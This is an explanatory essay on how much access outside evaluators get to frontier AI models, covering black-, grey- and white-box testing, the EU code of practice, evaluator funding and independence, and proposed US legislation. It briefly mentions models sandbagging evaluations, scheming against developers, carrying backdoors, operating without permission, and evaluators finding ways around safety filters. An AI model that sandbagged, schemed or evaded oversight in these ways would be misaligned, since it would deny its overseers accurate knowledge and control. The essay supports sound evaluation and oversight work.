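*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between what evaluators can do with a model, what the company tells them about it, and how much time they get. It builds on earlier work on "structured access", in which outsiders run approved tests through a controlled interface while the model stays on the company's servers. Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager investigated in 2023 which kinds of access researchers needed.

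### What each level of access can reveal

Evaluators with no special access test the product that any customer can buy, so they find problems only after the public has the model. They can find faults that affect ordinary users, but they learn less about what the underlying model could do. If the product doesn't explain how to grow a dangerous virus, the model may lack the information, or a filter may have blocked the answer. Limits on the number of requests can also prevent evaluators from running enough tests for a reliable result.

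The next level is an interface with fewer safeguards. Some companies give evaluators a "helpful-only" model, which answers harmful requests as readily as any others, or let them switch off the filters. OpenAI gave such a model to a panel of biology specialists before it released GPT-5. The specialists tried their own scenarios and scored separately how much the model would help an expert and a novice. Several organizations could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This can expose sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test.

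Access to an unreleased model lets evaluators warn of dangers while the company can still delay or change the release. They may also get several versions saved during training to see when a dangerous ability appeared. But the company may keep changing the model, so the version it releases may differ from the one the evaluators tested.

All of this is "black-box" access, in which evaluators see only what goes into the model and what comes out. They can try only a tiny fraction of the possible questions, and they may miss a rare answer. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. The chance of seeing it at least once in 1,000 attempts is:

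1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1,000 ≈ 0.095, or about 10%

If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator would need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it. The evaluator can instead calculate the 1-in-10,000 figure from a single pass through the answer by combining log-probabilities, which measure how likely the model was to produce each successive piece of text. But this works only for an answer the evaluator has already written down, and a model can word the same dangerous advice in many ways.

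Charnock and colleagues class both log-probabilities and fine-tuning as "grey-box" access. Fine-tuning means training the model further on the evaluator's own examples. If a little extra training brings out a dangerous skill, the model's safety training probably hid the skill without removing it. Anyone who stole the model could bring out the skill in the same way.

With full "white-box" access, evaluators can also read and change the model's internal states as it works. They can look for patterns associated with lying, or for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change the model's behavior. The evidence for these methods comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried them on a closed commercial model. The methods would probably work on closed models too, but nobody outside the companies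 has shown how much they would reveal.

Outside researchers can use a breakdown of the training data to see what a model may have learned about pathogens, for example, and decide what to test. With internal test reports, they can check whether the company tested the model thoroughly enough, or published only the results it got with the safeguards on. Companies have shared little of this information. In one earlier evaluation, OpenAI assured METR that its own results did not contradict METR's, but METR could not verify this.

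One kind of access can't always make up for the lack of another. A backdoor is very hard to find by asking a model questions, even for someone who has seen all the training data. Deep access is also of little use without enough time. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their users or developers, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually have to rely on existing tests and can't design new ones or repeat those that failed.

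### "Appropriate" access under the EU code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, commits the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. It calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations. It also calls for access to the versions with the fewest safeguards, and to their chains of thought, when outsiders monitor a model after its release. Otherwise, the code leaves "appropriate" largely undefined, and a company may follow "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative".

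Charnock and colleagues proposed a level of access to match each phrase:

| Phrase in the code | Access to the model | Information | Business days |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Best practice" | Questions and answers, including a version without refusals | Topics in the training data, details of safeguards, brief assurances about internal tests | At least 20 |
| "The state of the art" | Also fine-tuning and log-probabilities | Also the methods used in internal tests | At least 20 |
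| "More innovative" | Also internal states | Also the contents of the training data and full internal reports | More than 20 |

This is the researchers' reading of the code, and they acknowledge that others may read it differently. The first row is meant to describe both accepted practice and the code's minimum. But the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a quarter of the 20 days, so at least one major company fell short of that minimum in 2025. The researchers think companies could already provide the second level without serious security risks.

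### Who chooses, pays and publishes

Evaluators reach closed models by several routes:

| Route | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's testing program | OpenAI | OpenAI, unless the evaluator declines | OpenAI must approve |
| METR | METR and the company agree on a review | Donors and governments, with free model use from companies | Varies; Anthropic could redact non-public information in 2026 |
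| Commercial evaluators | Usually the company they test | Usually the same company | The contract |
| Government institutes | The government, with the company's consent | Taxpayers | The institute, within its agreement with the company |
| University researchers without special terms | The researchers themselves | Universities, grants and sometimes company credits | The researchers themselves |

OpenAI described its terms in unusual detail in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The company says that outside testers sign nondisclosure agreements and that it offers all of them compensation, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. Payment never depends on the results, but OpenAI does not disclose the amounts.

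OpenAI also reviews and approves what testers publish, checking for both confidentiality and factual accuracy. The accuracy check goes further than the Pentagon's review of the laser weapons report, which covered only secrets, because it lets the company dispute the findings. METR, Apollo Research and the cybersecurity firm Irregular have all published reports after OpenAI's review, so OpenAI does not suppress all outside work, but outsiders can't tell what it has refused to approve or has softened.

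Under the excerpts from OpenAI's contract, confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, anything a tester creates using those models, and the terms of the contract. One excerpt requires written approval for any publication, while another exempts noncommercial research on versions that the public can use. The exemption doesn't cover the helpful-only version, which is never released to the public, so an evaluator who finds a dangerous ability in it still needs OpenAI's permission to publish. Another clause ends confidentiality after two years for anything that isn't a trade secret.

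OpenAI sometimes asks outsiders to review its experiments rather than run their own. Before it released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it trained the model to be as dangerous as possible to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Few outside groups could have afforded this experiment. Reviewers recommended changes to the methods, and OpenAI publicly listed the ones it had adopted and explained why it rejected the rest. Like the Jasons who reviewed the weapons laboratories' work on plutonium in 2006, these reviewers depended on experiments by the organization they were checking.

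### Money, computing and staff

METR does not accept money from AI companies or donations from employees of the leading ones. According to METR, its funders include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on the risk of losing control of AI systems. AI companies still work with METR, whose *Why donate?* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as participants in a pilot study of whether AI agents inside those companies could start operating without permission.

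However, METR uses a significant amount of free model time from the companies. This is hard to object to when the evaluator is testing the donor's own model, since it would be odd for a company to charge for its own inspection. Free use for other research is more like a gift, and an evaluator who comes to rely on it would be hurt by losing it. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI gave MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, an estimated $120,000 worth of access to its products, according to MATS's *Financial Transparency*.

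A rich donor can pay for computing instead. Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index that Anthropic adapted, lists a $600,000 grant for computing in July 2026 on its *Support us* page. The grant came from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, which also gave Epoch $2.74 million in March for tracking data centers and $22.7 million in October for general support. The three grants total about $26 million, though some of the money may be for later years. JASON received about $7 million a year from all its sponsors before 2019. The grants free Epoch from having to ask AI companies for support, but they also make it depend heavily on one funder.

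Commercial evaluators are less independent if a few AI companies provide most of their income. Even when no payment depends on a result, a firm that wants next year's contract has a reason to stay on good terms with the client.

Evaluators and companies also compete for the same people. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explained in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work for an AI company, because companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they train their models. Barnes had worked at OpenAI, as had Paul Christiano, who led its alignment research and in 2024 became head of AI safety at the US government's institute. Former employees know where to look for problems, but evaluators who hope to join an AI company may be reluctant to offend a future employer, and those who review several companies may unintentionally pass one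 company's methods to another.

### Government institutes

The British government set aside £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that the institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers.

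The two institutes have had deeper access than most private evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI let them test several versions of the filters that block dangerous requests, and gave them details such as how the filters worked and which weaknesses the companies already knew about. This made it easier for the institutes to find ways around the filters, and the companies could then fix those flaws.

A government institute doesn't depend on company fees, but its government can change its purpose. CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it and gave it a mandate centered on national security, including looking for backdoors in foreign adversaries' AI systems. A draft bill from June 2026 would write CAISI into law and fund it, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Companies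 would have to publish their safety plans and submit to independent verification, but would not need government approval to release a model.

### Researchers without special terms

University researchers who test public products choose their own questions and publish what they like. Their main constraint is computing power, which even a tenured professor with a secure salary may depend on a company to provide. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* reports that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight to the private sector, and that academics rely on corporate partnerships for computing, which influences the questions they ask.

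These researchers also lack the legal protection of a contract. Testing a model's safeguards often means asking for things the company's terms of use forbid, so the company can close the researcher's account or threaten to sue. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor", under which companies would promise not to do either to people who test in good faith and report problems responsibly. This would be a small burden for companies, but they would have to distinguish researchers from attackers who claim to be researchers. A voluntary promise would also be only as reliable as the company that made it, and it would not bind prosecutors.

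Even published results may be hard to check. When a company replaces a model and withdraws the old version, nobody outside the company can repeat the original test.

### Security and secrecy

Evaluators complain that access comes late, covers too little, and lasts only as long as the company wants. Companies reply that a leading model is among their most valuable assets, and that each new person with access increases the risk of losing it. Hurel and colleagues describe how the two positions reinforce each other. Developers worried about security restrict access, which leaves evaluators without the information they need to do useful work.

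The paper comes from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, and draws on the views of 39 experts, including people from AI companies. Google supported the project. The paper lists seven risks, ranging from theft of the model to accounts that still work after an evaluation ends.

Some of these risks come from the same data that makes a test more accurate. With enough log-probabilities, for example, an evaluator can work out a model's size and parts of its design. Someone with a helpful-only model could use it to plan a cyberattack, and a list of a filter's weaknesses would help anyone trying to get past it.

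The proposed safeguards resemble the rules for government secrets. Evaluators would see only what their task required, through accounts that expire automatically. The company would log what they did. After a background check, they could read the most sensitive documents in a room at the company. Secure enclaves, which are sealed computing environments, might eventually let outsiders run tests without seeing the model itself, but current versions are inefficient for very large computations and require everyone involved to be online at once.

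Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely, and think such measures could control most of the risk, as they do for auditors and inspectors in other industries. That seems right for access to log-probabilities and fine-tuning. The comparison is weaker for access to the weights, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any safeguards, and the company could not get the copy back. On-site testing would reduce that danger, but it would also let the company watch the evaluators work.

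Some reasons for restricting access deserve less weight than others. Charnock and colleagues list as a security risk the damage to a company's reputation if troubling behavior became public. A company will want to avoid that damage, but one purpose of an outside evaluation is to reveal such behavior.

### Hired auditors or government evaluators

On December 3, 2026, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. The companies had signed a voluntary AI safety accord in September that set no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also promised to have minimum standards for technical safety controls in place by January 31, 2027, and to aim for a review by an independent committee of each company's board by then. The auditors have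 no deadline for finishing their work, and the published commitment does not specify what they may see. Each company can therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor of its choice.

Anthropic has proposed a stricter version of this arrangement. In October 2026, Politico reported on a confidential draft bill that the company had shown to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes the terms. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the companies they evaluated could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the evaluation.

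That duty would be an improvement, because the company could no longer decide whether the government heard about the most serious findings. But it would apply only in extreme cases. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The draft would also override some state laws.

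Three members of the House, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, went much further with the SAFE AI Act, publishing an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft on December 2. "No industry gets to police itself," Jacobs said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*, the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and CAISI could limit how fast a company's models improved.

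Two competing bills, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, would leave the testing to independent organizations. Neither they nor the SAFE AI Act had become law by early December. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, and by then the companies would probably have replaced their current models several times.

Using government evaluators would stop companies from choosing and paying their own examiners, and a company could not end the evaluators' access because it disliked a finding. But the evaluators would answer to an administration with its own interests, which could quickly redirect them, as the 2025 change in CAISI's mandate shows. Evaluators who work inside a company for years may also come to see its problems as the company does. Independent organizations are better protected from political pressure, provided the law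 guarantees their access and someone other than the company pays them.

### Proposals for a JASON for AI

JASON studied AI for the Pentagon in a January 2017 report, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence Relevant to DoD*. The Jasons were impressed by recent progress in deep learning, the method behind today's models, but warned that it was hard to verify or explain what such systems did, a problem that outside evaluators still have. They also thought that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person, was not advancing rapidly and deserved only modest investment, a judgment that now looks wrong. At the time, the Jasons could draw on published research for most of the field's important results, but AI companies no longer publish most of theirs.

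Nobody seems to have published an influential proposal for a "JASON for AI", whose members would choose their successors and have standing access to companies' secrets. The better-known proposals for expert panels take the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as their model. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), for example, suggested two efforts. One, under the United Nations, would produce broad reports every few years and involve governments so that officials would accept the findings. The other, led by independent scientists, would report every year on the risks of advanced AI, because the subject changes too fast for the slower process.

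The IPCC assesses research that is already available, so a panel built like it would not give anyone access to a company's internal work. A panel built like JASON would need an agreement with each company, or a law, to see unreleased models and training records. Its members would also need enough computing power of their own to test the companies' claims. The Jasons could check a claim about a rail gun or a laser with equations and a few weeks in an office, but evaluators often have to run an AI model thousands of times to learn what it can do.
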